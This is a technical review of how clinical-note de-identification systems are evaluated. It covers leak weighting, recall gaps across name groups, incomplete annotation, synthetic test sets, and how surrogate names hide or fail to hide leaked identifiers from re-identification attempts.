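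Weighting each identifier by its rarity can distinguish a rare surname from a common one, which a single weight for the whole category can't. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) measures rarity with a language model, giving more weight to words the model gives a low probability. However, the paper uses these weights for precision, to measure how much information a system removed unnecessarily. They would be less reliable for measuring leaks, because a misspelled hospital name is harder to predict than the correct spelling but no more identifying.

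HHS says experts also consider whether outside sources record a detail next to a name, which rarity doesn't show. A medical record number is unique, but a stranger without access to the hospital's system can't look it up, whereas a telephone number may be in a public directory.

None of these methods fully accounts for what a reader can infer. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) still reports recall separately for direct and quasi-identifiers, but it adds protection rates for each person described in a document, because a reader may work out a detail that the system masked. The Greek companion's surname is a leak of this kind, and a weight based on a category such as "relative's name" would probably be too low for it.

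### Are the weights arbitrary?

One objection to weights is that nobody can say whether leaking a telephone number is ten or a thousand times as serious as leaking a hospital name, and the choice can change which system looks better. For example, we can compare the Morpheus leaks with those of a hypothetical second system that leaves 20 institutional details, 20 partial patient details and 8 complete patient details in the same notes.

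| Weights (institutional, partial, complete) | Morpheus | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 271 | 48 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 1,189 | 1,020 |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 3,889 | 8,220 |

If missed partial details have a weight of 10, the ranking reverses when one missed complete value counts as much as about 134 missed hospital names. No experiment has established what that weight should be, and a developer could choose one that favours their own product.

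Unweighted scores also involve a choice of weights, because they count every identifier equally, which few people would defend. Leaving a category out of the evaluation gives it a weight of zero. Rorris and colleagues compare their result with a study by Wiest and colleagues, in which a language model removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from German clinical letters. Wiest's team didn't count dates of care or institutional details as identifiers, and those two categories account for 254 of the 271 leaks in the Greek notes.

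It is better to publish the number of leaks in each category, as Rorris and colleagues did, so that readers can apply their own weights. Often they won't need weights to compare two systems. For example, a system that left 150 institutional details, 40 partial details and 2 complete ones would be better than Morpheus under any positive weights. When the ranking depends on the weights, a hospital can use the breakdown to calculate the point at which the ranking reverses and decide which side of it their own weights fall on.

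A breakdown still involves judgement, since someone has to define the categories and assign each leak to one. Rorris and colleagues could publish the full text of every leak because their patients were invented. A hospital can't do that with real notes, but it can have two people classify the leaks independently and report how often they agree. The counts also leave out any identifier the annotators missed, and Palacios and colleagues found that annotators can systematically overlook hospital-specific identifiers.

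### Are hospital names harmless?

Rorris and colleagues point out that Safe Harbor does not require removing the hospital's name, and they treat the institutional leaks as less serious. The pattern appears in real notes as well as synthetic text. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two ophthalmologists reviewed 480 real notes that Philter had processed and found ten leaks, seven of which were names of private clinics. But they removed those names too, noting that a clinic combined with a medical condition might identify someone.

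The best-known evidence for that concern is Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*. Sweeney paid $50 for a database of 648,384 Washington State hospital stays from 2011. It contained no names or street addresses, but each record included the hospital, the month of discharge, the diagnoses, and the patient's sex, age in months and five-digit ZIP code.

Sweeney then searched newspapers from the same year for stories about people in hospital, most of whom had been in road accidents or assaults. The stories usually gave a name, an age, a place of residence and the reason for the stay, and more than half named the hospital. A public records service supplied dates of birth and ZIP codes. After Sweeney excluded stories about hospitals in other states, 81 people remained. A program compared each person's details with every record in the database and accepted a match only if exactly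 one record fitted.

It matched 35 of the 81 people, or 43%. A journalist reached eight of them, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. Ten of the 35 records included sensitive information unrelated to the news story, such as a venereal disease or drug dependency.

The study shows that a hospital's name can help identify a patient, because newspapers print it next to the patient's name. The study doesn't show how much the hospital's name contributed, since Sweeney didn't repeat the matching without it. A few matches required the program to ignore the hospital or another detail that didn't fit. The 43% also doesn't apply to patients in general, because all 81 people had been in the news.

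The Washington data were also more detailed than Safe Harbor allows. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the test elsewhere and uniquely matched 69 of 244 people in Maine and 16 of 47 in Vermont. When they reduced the data to the Safe Harbor standard, the matches fell to 8 in Maine and 5 in Vermont. Most of the risk, but not all, came from details that Safe Harbor removes.

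How serious an institutional leak is therefore depends on what else is in the note and what the recipients already know. If one hospital releases its own notes under its own name, readers learn nothing new from the letterhead. In that case, 197 of the 199 institutional leaks in the Greek study would be harmless. If 50 hospitals of similar size pool their notes without saying which came from where, each letterhead rules out 98% of the candidates. In both cases, readers can learn something about a particular patient from the name of a referring hospital or small specialist clinic.

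### Some patients' names leak more often

The severity of a miss is related to its frequency. A system is more likely to miss an unusual name, and an unusual name also identifies the person more easily. An average over all patients hides both effects.

Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, measured the differences between groups directly. They made 16 sets of names that varied by sex, race, popularity and the decade when the first names were popular in the US, and inserted them into 100 templates based on real discharge records. They then ran nine systems on the resulting 16,000 notes. Since the notes were otherwise the same, differences in recall came from the names.

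Most of the systems had statistically significant gaps on most of the four dimensions, and the gaps were larger for race and popularity than for sex and decade. The commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all found White and Hispanic names more reliably than Black and Asian ones. On average, the nine systems did better on very rare White names than on more common Asian names.

The team measured each gap as the average distance between a group's recall and the overall recall. NeuroNER had the largest gap for race, 0.045, with an overall recall of 94.4%. These gaps look small because they are measured in recall rather than misses. Suppose four equally large groups have recalls of 98%, 96%, 92% and 90%. The average distance from the overall recall of 94% is only 0.03, but the system misses names in the last group five times as often as in the first. The difference in exposure grows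 when a note repeats the name.

A tool can perform about equally across races and still miss many names. In this test, Philter missed about 21% of names in every racial group.

The names the systems missed most often contained English words or place names. The two worst were An Dizon and An Son, and Cleveland Spikes came fifth. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in names such as May, Jordan and Brown. This ambiguity doesn't fully explain the gap between racial groups, because differences remained when Xiao and colleagues used only first names with a second meaning.

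Retraining NeuroNER on clinical notes with varied names from all 16 sets raised its recall on names it had not seen from 95.3% to 97.8% and reduced the racial gap from 0.044 to 0.019. Retraining on the same notes with only popular names lowered recall to 86.5% and widened the gap to 0.065. A hospital that builds its training data from a list of common names can therefore make the problem worse.

Later work suggests that newer models still show these differences. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained models on English notes with invented US identifiers, then replaced the names, addresses, telephone numbers and other identifiers with ones typical of speakers of other languages. They prompted the largest model, Llama-70B, without additional training.

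| Recall | US | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Llama-8B | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Llama-70B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

BERT, a small neural tagger, missed 1% of the US identifiers but 25% of the Bengali ones. Llama-70B did well on both, but it removed more ordinary text and processed only about 10 words a second, compared with more than 2,000 for BERT. Most models had similar recall for men's and women's names.

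Varied training data again closed most of the gap. After training on identifiers from all the groups, BERT found at least 99.5% of them in each group. When the team left the tested group out of training, BERT still found between 97.5% and 99.7%. These results may be optimistic, because the software that generated the identifiers has few values for some languages. The scores also combine all types of identifier, so part of the original drop may come from unfamiliar telephone numbers or addresses rather than names.

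Many evaluations can't detect such gaps. All but one of the patients in the Greek notes had a name in Greek script. The Australian study excluded reports about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children because research on their records would need a separate study designed with Indigenous researchers. It therefore provides no evidence of how well the system would protect those children.

To check its own notes, a hospital can group patients by recorded ethnicity, language or how common their surname is, and report recall on patients' names and the leak rate for each group. It will probably have to oversample small groups, because finding no leaks among a handful of patients is weak evidence about the rest of the group.

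## Whether the test set can reveal the errors that matter

Every measure so far assumes that the annotators marked all the identifiers in the test notes and that those notes resemble the ones in the release. If the annotators overlook the name of a clinic, it will not count as a leak in any score. If the test notes come from one department and the release from twenty, the scores apply only to that department.

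### How many identifiers annotators miss

*Computer-Assisted De-Identification of Free Text in the MIMIC II Database* (Douglass, Clifford and colleagues, 2004) measured how well people find identifiers. The team hired 11 clinicians to mark identifiers in 2,646 intensive-care nursing notes. Three clinicians read each note independently, and another decided which of their markings were right. The team then ran a simple rule-based program over the same notes, and a clinician checked anything it found that the readers had not marked.

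Individual clinicians found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers, even though the team offered a $200 bonus to the best reader in each group. They were right about 98% of what they marked, so almost all their errors were omissions. The last column below is calculated from the average for one reader.

| Readers whose markings are combined | Average recall | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
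| One | 81% | Not applicable |
| Two | 94% | 96.4% |
| Three | 98% | 99.3% |

Groups of clinicians missed more identifiers than expected by chance, which suggests that some identifiers are hard for everyone to spot. The program found the last 2% of identifiers, which none of the clinicians had marked, although its own recall was only 85%. Even these figures may be too favourable, because an identifier that the program and all the clinicians missed is absent from the reference and so isn't counted as a miss.

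The 2008 paper on PhysioNet's deid, *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, repeats the range of 63% to 94% and describes a less laborious check on a different set of notes. Fourteen reviewers each read about 130 of the 1,836 notes, which an early version of the software had already processed, and marked only the identifiers that remained. They found about 27 per 100,000 words. Nobody had counted the identifiers in the original text, so the team assumed the same density as in its earlier collection, 474 per 100,000 words, and estimated a recall of 94.3%. If each reviewer noticed only 81% of the remaining identifiers, recall would be about 93.0%.

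The effect of an incomplete reference is easy to calculate. If u is the share of real identifiers that the annotators missed, then:

True recall = (1 − u) × recall on marked identifiers + u × recall on unmarked identifiers

An evaluator can measure only the first of these two recalls. Suppose two annotators together miss 6% of the identifiers, as the pairs of clinicians did on average in 2004. A system with a measured recall of 99% then has a true recall somewhere between 93.1% and 99.1%, depending on how many of the unmarked identifiers it removes. A hospital that needs a true recall of 99.9% can't use such a reference to confirm that a system achieves it.

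Today's annotators may do better. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* reports that two physician-researchers in Antwerp independently marked 300 hospital notes and found 98.8% and 98.5% of the identifying characters. But they built the reference from their own markings, so it leaves out anything they both missed.

### The Texas Children's Hospital study

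In August 2026, Palacios and colleagues reported a case in which gaps in the reference changed which system looked best. They used 100 cancer notes from 96 patients, drawn at random from notes written since 2021. The reference contained 5,322 identifiers, of which 72.1% were dates and 22.3% were names.

They compared eight language models with two simple baselines and two purpose-built systems: Stanford's TiDE (the predecessor of TIDE 2.0) and a tagger called OpenMed PII. Every system received only the text of the notes, so TiDE ran without its usual list of each patient's known identifiers. The table gives results for four of the language models and all the other systems. The precision of Opus and TiDE is calculated from their F1.

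| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 88% |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69% |
| General tagger plus patterns | 77.3% | 34% |
| TiDE | 75.9% | 80% |
| Patterns alone | 57.4% | 96% |

The language models did especially well on identifiers in unusual formats. TiDE found every medical record number but only 48% of telephone numbers and 16% of miscellaneous identifying codes. Still, no language model removed every annotated identifier from more than 65% of the notes.

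The team then noticed that the language models were removing text that looked like identifiers but the annotators hadn't marked. The scoring had counted all 414 of these cases across the 100 notes as false positives. They included abbreviations for the hospital, names of buildings and codes for operating rooms. A domain expert reviewed 49 of them, taken from the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most. These covered 22 different terms, and the expert judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers.

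The hospital had trained its annotators to mark identifiers of this kind, so the building names they missed were errors by its own rule. The expert had not simply applied a broader definition, although opinions differ on whether US law requires a hospital to remove building names.

When the team marked the 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes, the number of identifiers rose from 1,531 to 1,758. The annotators had therefore missed at least 13% of the identifiers in those notes. The table shows how this changed the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three prompts.

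| Prompt | F1, 100 notes, original reference | Recall, 100 notes, original reference | Recall, ten notes, corrected reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HIPAA categories | 0.918 | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Adds local identifiers | 0.883 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Also warns against over-redaction | 0.893 | 0.969 | 0.981 |

The standard prompt has the highest F1 of the three on the original reference, but on the corrected reference it misses 15% of the identifiers, while the other two miss about 2%. The choice of notes doesn't explain the drop in recall, because the standard prompt's recall on the same ten notes was 0.972 before the correction. It found about 1,488 of the 1,531 identifiers in the original reference and about 1,489 of the 1,758 in the corrected one, so it had removed almost none of the 227 identifiers that the annotators missed.

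The annotators and the standard prompt missed the same kind of identifier, so the original score didn't reveal the problem. The third prompt removed 222 of the 227, and scoring against the original reference would have counted each of these correct removals as an error. In the ten notes, that would have lowered the third prompt's precision from 0.84 to roughly 0.74. In general, an incomplete reference lowers the score of a system that finds what the annotators overlooked, but doesn't affect the score of a system that overlooks it too.

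The reference and the system being tested may miss the same identifiers. This is a particular concern when a language model helps to make the reference, as one did for the Stanford test notes described in *Tide 2.0 Alpha Release*. Reviewers can easily correct a wrong suggestion, but they may be less likely to notice an identifier that the model never suggested. A language model tested on such notes may therefore score higher than it should.

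Palacios and colleagues use the corrected scores only to compare systems on these ten notes, for three reasons. They chose the notes because the disagreement there was greatest, which favours the models. The corrected reference covers only the 22 terms that came up in the review, so it may still be incomplete. The models had also proposed those terms, so their corrected scores partly reflect their own output. Nobody knows how many of the other 365 cases were real identifiers, and the perfect result on 49 can't be used to estimate the number because those cases were not a random sample.

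The prompts have a similar weakness. The team wrote the prompt additions after studying errors in the same 100 notes, so the gains may be smaller on new notes.

### When the release differs from the test notes

TiDE had poor recall on the Texas hospital's cancer notes, but it found 97.6% of the identifiers in 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, the highest recall of any system tested. The neurology notes had about eight identifiers each, compared with 53 in the cancer notes, and few of the local abbreviations that TiDE can't recognise. Different groups also annotated the two sets. A hospital that tested only the neurology notes could reasonably choose TiDE for its recall and then miss a quarter of the identifiers in its cancer notes.

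A change of setting can also reverse the ranking of two systems. In September 2026, *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* compared two Dutch taggers with the same design, one trained on 4,470 annotated notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other trained only on synthetic notes. The table also includes Qwen3-8B, a small language model that the team ran locally with a simple prompt. The figures are the share of identifying characters each system found.

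| System | 300 synthetic notes | 300 hospital notes | 100 primary-care notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital-trained tagger | 96.6% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Synthetic-trained tagger | 99.8% | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 84.2% | 60.8% |

The first tagger missed 1.1% of identifying characters in notes from its own hospital and 13.0% in notes from a general practice. The other tagger did better on the general practice notes by 3.3 percentage points (interval 1.7 to 5.2). The first tagger probably did worse there because a system trained at one hospital also learns that hospital's habits, such as how its staff write names and dates.

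The change of setting does not account for all of the fall. All the systems did worse on the primary-care notes, so those notes may be harder. One physician annotated them, whereas two annotated the hospital notes. The same physician also annotated the hospital tagger's training notes and helped annotate the hospital test set, so the tagger may have learned some of that person's habits and received credit for them.

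Studies of US notes show that a tagger trained on one set of notes can perform unpredictably on another. The tagger that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes had been trained on i2b2 notes. Burkin takes that figure from *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023). *A Deep Learning Architecture for De-identification of Patient Notes* (2018) reports that another i2b2-trained tagger did worse than chance on nursing notes. But in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (Hartman, Howell and colleagues, 2020), a third tagger, trained on the 2014 i2b2 notes, caught 92.9% of the names in PhysioNet's nursing notes. The 39% therefore shows how poorly a tagger can do on new notes, but it is a poor basis for predicting how any particular system will do.

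Hartman and colleagues' tagger had a recall of 76.6% on the nursing notes, and most of the identifiers it missed were local terms such as "PMICU" and "cath lab" rather than names. These terms never occur in the i2b2 notes. Excluding locations, recall was 89.1%. PhysioNet's deid has a similar weakness even though it uses rules. When its developers removed its lists of local people and places, recall on locations fell from 97% to 37%, while recall on names hardly changed.

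Missing note types also matter. *Performance of Automatic De-identification Across Different Note Types* (2021) found that adding notes from the University of Washington to the i2b2 training data raised F1 by an average of 12.3 points across note types. Radiology reports, which are absent from the i2b2 data, gained most from local training.

*Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents* (Ferrández, South and colleagues, 2012) may be the most relevant test for a hospital that plans to use a system unchanged. The study ran five systems on Veterans Health Administration notes to see whether any would reach 90% recall with 80% precision. None did, and the best recall was 78%. These systems are old, but recall measured on another institution's notes is no more reliable a guide for a newer system.

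### What synthetic notes can and cannot show

A team that writes its own test notes can avoid some of these problems. It knows where it put each identifier, so the reference can be almost complete. It can also include as many rare formats as it likes.

A high score on synthetic notes is weak evidence of performance on real ones. The Dutch tagger trained on synthetic notes missed 0.2% of identifying characters in synthetic notes, 3.9% in hospital notes and 9.7% in primary-care notes. Its developers used the same workflow to produce the training notes and the synthetic test notes, so the test probably repeated patterns that the tagger had learned. They also trained an English version, which found 99.7% of the identifying characters in one outside synthetic collection and 98.9% in another, but they state that these results don't establish how well it would work on real English notes.

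Synthetic text can also hide differences between systems. Burkin tested several tools on ASQ-PHI, a set of 1,051 short medical search queries written by a language model. GLiNER, the general tagger, found 99.2% of the identifiers in these queries, almost as many as the best system, but it found 76.8% in the nursing notes and 61.7% in the partly synthetic discharge summaries.

Invented values can make a test too hard as well as too easy. The organisers of the 2006 i2b2 task replaced some names with strings such as "FREIERMFETHBREUN". Taggers that Hartman and colleagues trained on other collections found only 77% to 88% of the names in those notes, but more than 92% in every other collection. The 2006 notes were also poor training data. A tagger trained on them found 69% of the names in the nursing notes, compared with 93% for the one trained on the 2014 notes.

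Synthetic notes are most useful for finding faults. If a system misses telephone numbers with spaces in a synthetic note, it will probably miss them in a real one. But a system that misses nothing in synthetic notes may still miss identifiers in real notes if they appear in formats the synthetic notes didn't include.

### How to look for the errors a test set leaves out

The most direct remedy is to test on a random sample of the notes the hospital intends to release. Such a sample has the right mix of departments, authors and formats, and can expose a serious fault quickly. When Hartman and colleagues applied a tagger trained on discharge summaries to radiology reports, its recall was 65.7%. Of the 597 identifiers it missed, 577 were record numbers printed at the top of the reports. Adding one rule raised recall to 99.4%.

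A random sample contains few rare cases, though, and local annotators may overlook the same abbreviations as the annotators in Texas. The sample must also come from the whole release. Ferrández and colleagues made sure to include less common note types, but they used only documents of more than 500 words, so their results don't cover short notes.

To learn about rare problems, a hospital can deliberately include more of the notes it expects to be difficult. The drawback is that the overall score no longer describes the release. Suppose 5% of the notes are scanned letters with unusual layouts. Reviewers check 300 of these and find leaks in 60, then check 300 ordinary notes and find leaks in 3. The combined leak rate is 10.5%, but this overstates the problem because half the sample consists of scanned letters. Weighting each group by its share of the release gives the right estimate:

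0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

This works only if the hospital knows how many notes of each kind it has and samples randomly within each kind. *Tide 2.0 Alpha Release* reports that Stanford drew some notes at random and chose others to cover as wide a range of patients and texts as possible. The deliberately chosen notes make the test broader, but an unweighted average over the whole set doesn't estimate recall on Stanford's notes in general.

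Evaluators can also enrich a test set by writing difficult cases into real notes. The deid team added 211 identifiers and confusing medical terms, such as "Parkinson's tremor", to 99 nursing notes. This raised the number of patients' names from 34 to 54. But invented cases have no natural frequency, and so no correct weight, so an evaluator should report results on them separately.

Reviewing the disagreements between systems and annotators, as the Texas team did, is an efficient way to correct a reference because reviewers read only the disputed text instead of every note. To reduce the bias towards the systems that proposed the corrections, a hospital can collect disputed text from several kinds of system, hide which one flagged it, and have people review a random sample from all the notes. Outside that sample, text that every system left in place will still go unreviewed. In the Texas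 study, the four best language models shared about a fifth of their misses.

The overlap between two annotators gives a rough estimate of how many identifiers both missed. If one marks 90 identifiers, the other marks 80, and 72 are the same, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. Together they have marked 98, so about two are missing. The formula assumes that the annotators miss identifiers independently. Since people tend to overlook the same difficult identifiers, as the 2004 clinicians did, the number missed is usually higher than the estimate.

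Perturbation tests need little new annotation because the evaluator changes one feature of a note whose identifiers are already marked, such as the format of the patient's name, and checks whether the system still finds them. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* took 100 notes from each of its three test sets and varied the names, their capitalisation and format, the format and values of dates, and the format of ages.

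Replacing the names with other names made no significant difference, but changing their format did. In the synthetic notes, a new format for patients' names lowered the hospital-trained tagger's recall by 19.2 percentage points. The synthetic-trained tagger lost at most 4.6 points in any test. Both had scored above 96% on the hospital notes, so this difference in fragility could not be seen from those scores. Changing the dates also reduced recall, which suggests that a system may get worse as new notes contain years later than those in its training data.

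These tests cover only the changes their designers thought to make, and they don't show how often the altered format occurs in practice. If a new format lowers recall on names by 20 points but only 5% of the names in a release use it, overall recall falls by one point. The losses are also uncertain because some of the MedDeID tests had as few as 19 relevant notes.

Finally, some evaluations use no reference annotation. Palacios and colleagues cite TEAM-PHI, which ranks de-identification models by the majority vote of AI evaluators. This avoids the cost of human annotation, but it replaces the annotators' errors with the evaluators' errors. If most of the evaluators don't recognise "WT MAIN OR" as the name of an operating room, the vote will favour a system that leaves it in.

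Burkin had a language model list the identifiers in a set of nursing notes and then check its own work by judging whether each one was genuine. The model rejected so many real identifiers that recall fell by 24.6 percentage points, which is a further reason for caution. Judging another system's output may be easier, and a vote among several models might cancel some of these errors. But even a correct ranking shows only which system is better, so people would still have to read a sample of the notes to estimate how many still contain identifiers.

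## Realistic replacements and whether leaks can be recognised

How much a missed identifier exposes a patient depends partly on whether a reader can tell that it is real, which depends on what the system put in place of the identifiers it found. Suppose a nurse wrote the following sentence about the invented patient, and the system missed the patient's name but found the other two identifiers.

| Version | Sentence |
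|---|---|
| Original | Maria Delgado asked us to call her daughter Ana or her neighbour Ruth Pell. |
| Placeholders | Maria Delgado asked us to call her daughter [NAME] or her neighbour [NAME]. |
| Surrogates | Maria Delgado asked us to call her daughter Grace or her neighbour Joan Tate. |

In the version with placeholders, the only name left must be real. The version with surrogates has three names, and nothing in the sentence shows which one is real. In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) proposed using surrogates to hide the identifiers that both people and programs miss.

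Stanford replaces names in its research notes this way. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes the practice and states that surrogates ensure a missed name will not be apparent. The tests below suggest that this claim is too strong.

### Leaks present, suspected and picked out

Surrogates don't change the number of leaks in the text. They change how many a reader can recognise, so an evaluator needs three counts:

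- leaks present: the real identifiers that remain
- leaks suspected: everything the reader believes to be real, rightly or wrongly
- leaks picked out: the suspected identifiers that really are real

The reader's recall is the number of leaked identifiers they correctly pick out divided by the number present. Their precision is the same number divided by the number of identifiers they suspected of being leaks.

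Suppose a set of notes contains 100 names, of which one is real and 99 are surrogates. A reader who picks one name at random has a 1% chance of being right. If an odd spelling or some other clue leads the reader to suspect five names, including the real one, recall is 100% and precision is 20%. The reader could then look up all five in a public directory to try to find the real one. Low precision therefore protects the patient only if the suspected names are hard to check.

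If a system replaces a share r of the names (its recall), a random guess that a name in the output is real will be right with probability 1 − r, which is 1% at 99% recall and 10% at 90%. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system sold by their employer. It replaced only 52.2% of the annotated identifiers in a set of Spanish clinical case reports, so almost half of the identifiers in the output were real, too many for the surrogates to hide.

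### Three tests on clinical notes

In the 2013 pilot study, two trained chart abstractors and an informatics specialist read 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes that an automated system had de-identified and inserted surrogates into. About 90% of the leaks were effectively concealed from the readers.

Carrell and colleagues calculated that if readers recognise only a tenth of the identifiers a system misses, a system with a recall of 94% to 98% would remove or hide between 99.4% and 99.8% of all identifiers. They noted that this estimate depends on the recognition rate holding for other notes, and called for more rigorous tests.

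In 2019 the same team published a much harder test, called a parrot attack because the attacker copies the hospital's own process. On the hospital side, a trained tagger found identifiers in 800 real outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State, and a program replaced them with surrogates before the notes were released. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, trained a new tagger on those markings and ran it on the other half.

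Most of the marked identifiers were surrogates, which had replaced identifiers the hospital's tagger found. The attacker's tagger therefore learned to find the same kinds of identifier. Any identifier it missed was more likely to be one the hospital's tagger had also missed, and so to be real. The attacker reviewed these cases by hand and correctly picked out 211 of 310 leaks (68% recall), but also wrongly suspected 191 surrogates (52% precision).

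The evaluation by Bao and colleagues supports the assumption behind this attack, that different systems tend to miss the same identifiers. They ran 11 detectors on the original text and compared the identifiers that the commercial system had replaced with those it had left. The detectors found 83.5% of the replaced dates but only 43.0% of the dates left in place. For names the gap was much smaller, 79.1% against 72.3%, so how much the overlap helps an attacker probably depends on the type of identifier.

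In its 2020 test, the team returned to human readers but asked them to attack the notes aggressively. The test used 200 documents, 100 from each of two healthcare organisations. Two of the four readers worked at the organisation the notes came from.

| Type of identifier | Leaks the readers picked out (recall) | Suspicions that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 9% | 37% |
| Patients' names | 23% | 57% |
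| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Organisation names | 45% | 55% |
| All types | 26.8% | 37.2% |

At these rates, if 100 patients' names had leaked, a reader would identify about 23 of them and mistake about 17 surrogates for real names. The reader would miss most of the leaked names, but more than half of the names they suspected would be real.

Readers in 2020 recognised more than twice the share of leaks that readers did in 2013, and the trained tagger in 2019 did better than either group. The notes and surrogates also differed between the tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the attackers' methods. Because the results vary this much, no single percentage describes how well surrogates hide leaks.

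### Surrogates that don't fit the text

A reader can narrow the search by ruling out obviously fake names. Bao and colleagues had two people judge 197 surrogates from the commercial system, and for 23% of them, both judges found the same kind of defect. The defective surrogates had letters replaced by x's, were cut short, or contradicted the rest of the document.

Defects at that rate don't help an attacker much. If one real name is hidden among 99 surrogates and the attacker can rule out 23 of them, a random guess among the remaining 77 names is right 1.3% of the time instead of 1%. Ruling out 90 surrogates would raise that to 10%.

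Surrogates can also be too typical. Bao and colleagues replaced the same identifiers with values from Faker, an open-source generator of invented data. Three detectors found the Faker values more often than the originals; Presidio found 78.9% of the Faker values and 75.9% of the originals. An attacker could therefore treat an unusual name as slightly more likely to be real.

An attacker who has the list the surrogates came from can do better, because any name that isn't on the list must be real. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, acknowledge this weakness in their software, which draws names from Faker's public lists. They plan to let hospitals supply private lists. Until then, patients with rare surnames are the most exposed, and de-identification systems are also more likely to miss their names.

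Context can also show which name is real. At the time of the Stanford paper, the hospital matched surrogates to a person's gender but not ethnicity. If a note says "Helen Novak" needs a Spanish interpreter and mentions "Delgado" once, a reader may guess that Delgado is the real name.

Dates and ages can conflict in the same way. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system changed a patient's birth date from June 1973 to June 1980 but left unchanged the visit date of September 2023 and a remark about the patient's "50th birthday last June". A reader can tell that the surrogate birth date is false and work out the true month and year from the remaining text.

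It is less clear how much such conflicts help a program. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) trained a classifier to tell texts with surrogates from untouched ones. Texts rewritten by a language model were about ten times better at passing for originals than texts in which a program had only swapped the names. This was because the new names in the rewritten texts fit the context better. But the classifier judged whole texts, which is easier than deciding which name in a text is real.

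### Consistent or varied surrogates

In the example by Das and colleagues, the system also gave one patient two surnames and one doctor two identities. Their own method, which records the people in a patient's notes and how they are connected, raised the consistency of these relationships from 62.1% to 92.5%. That helps researchers follow a patient or doctor through many notes.

Consistency can expose a missed name, however. If a note mentions Mrs Delgado ten times and the system changes nine mentions to "Mrs Novak", the remaining "Mrs Delgado" is conspicuous. Osborne and colleagues therefore compared three ways to choose surrogates:

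- Consistent: every mention of a name gets the same surrogate.
- Random: every mention gets a new surrogate.
- Markov: each mention has an even chance of repeating the previous surrogate or getting a new one.

Their example of the Markov method replaces six mentions of a name with Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria and Maria. Because Maria appears three times, a real name that appears up to three times would not stand out by its frequency. They counted a document as leaking only if it still contained more real identifiers than appearances of its most repeated surrogate. Under the consistent method, any miss counted as a leak.

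They simulated missed critical identifiers, such as patients' names, telephone numbers and record numbers, in 3,617 notes from 165 patients at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. When 0.1% of these identifiers were missed, 27.1% of documents leaked under the consistent method and 0.1% under the Markov method. When 5% were missed, nearly every document leaked under the consistent and random methods, and fewer did under the Markov method.

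The same number of real identifiers remained in the text under every method. The drop from 27.1% to 0.1% follows from the definition of a leak, and nobody tried to find the surviving identifiers. Osborne and colleagues say their method still needs testing against human readers, parrot attacks and language models.

The simulation also placed the misses at random, which favours the Markov method because varied surrogates hide occasional misses better than consistent ones do. A real system may miss an unfamiliar surname every time. If the surrogates are consistent, "Delgado" then appears throughout the note, just as a surrogate would, and is well hidden. Under the Markov method, other people's names would keep changing while "Delgado" stayed the same, which could draw attention to it.

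Simancek and Vydiswaran (2024), in *Handling Name Errors of a BERT-Based Text De-Identification System*, used a real tagger's errors instead of simulated ones. According to Osborne and colleagues, the average name leakage rate on 400 discharge summaries was 13.1% with random surrogates and 3.8% with Markov ones. These results support the Markov method over the random one but include no comparison with consistent replacement.

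### Repeated names and outside knowledge

A patient whose name leaks several times is easier to find. If a reader has a 23% chance of recognising each leak of a patient's name, as in the 2020 test, and the chances are independent, the reader has a 73% chance (1 − 0.77^5) of recognising at least one of five leaks.

Repetition can also reveal which names are real. Osborne and colleagues' software chooses surrogates separately for each document, so they differ from one note to the next, while a real name missed in several of a patient's notes stays the same. Patients in their collection had an average of 8,123 critical identifiers, so a system that missed only 0.1% would still leave about eight per patient. A recipient who can see which notes belong to the same patient could look for names that recur.

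Readers who know the hospital are also better at spotting leaks. In the 2020 test, readers from the originating organisation identified 32% of the leaks, compared with 22% for outside readers. Someone who grew up in Millbrook may know that the retired superintendent is called Delgado, in which case the surrogates around the name offer no protection.

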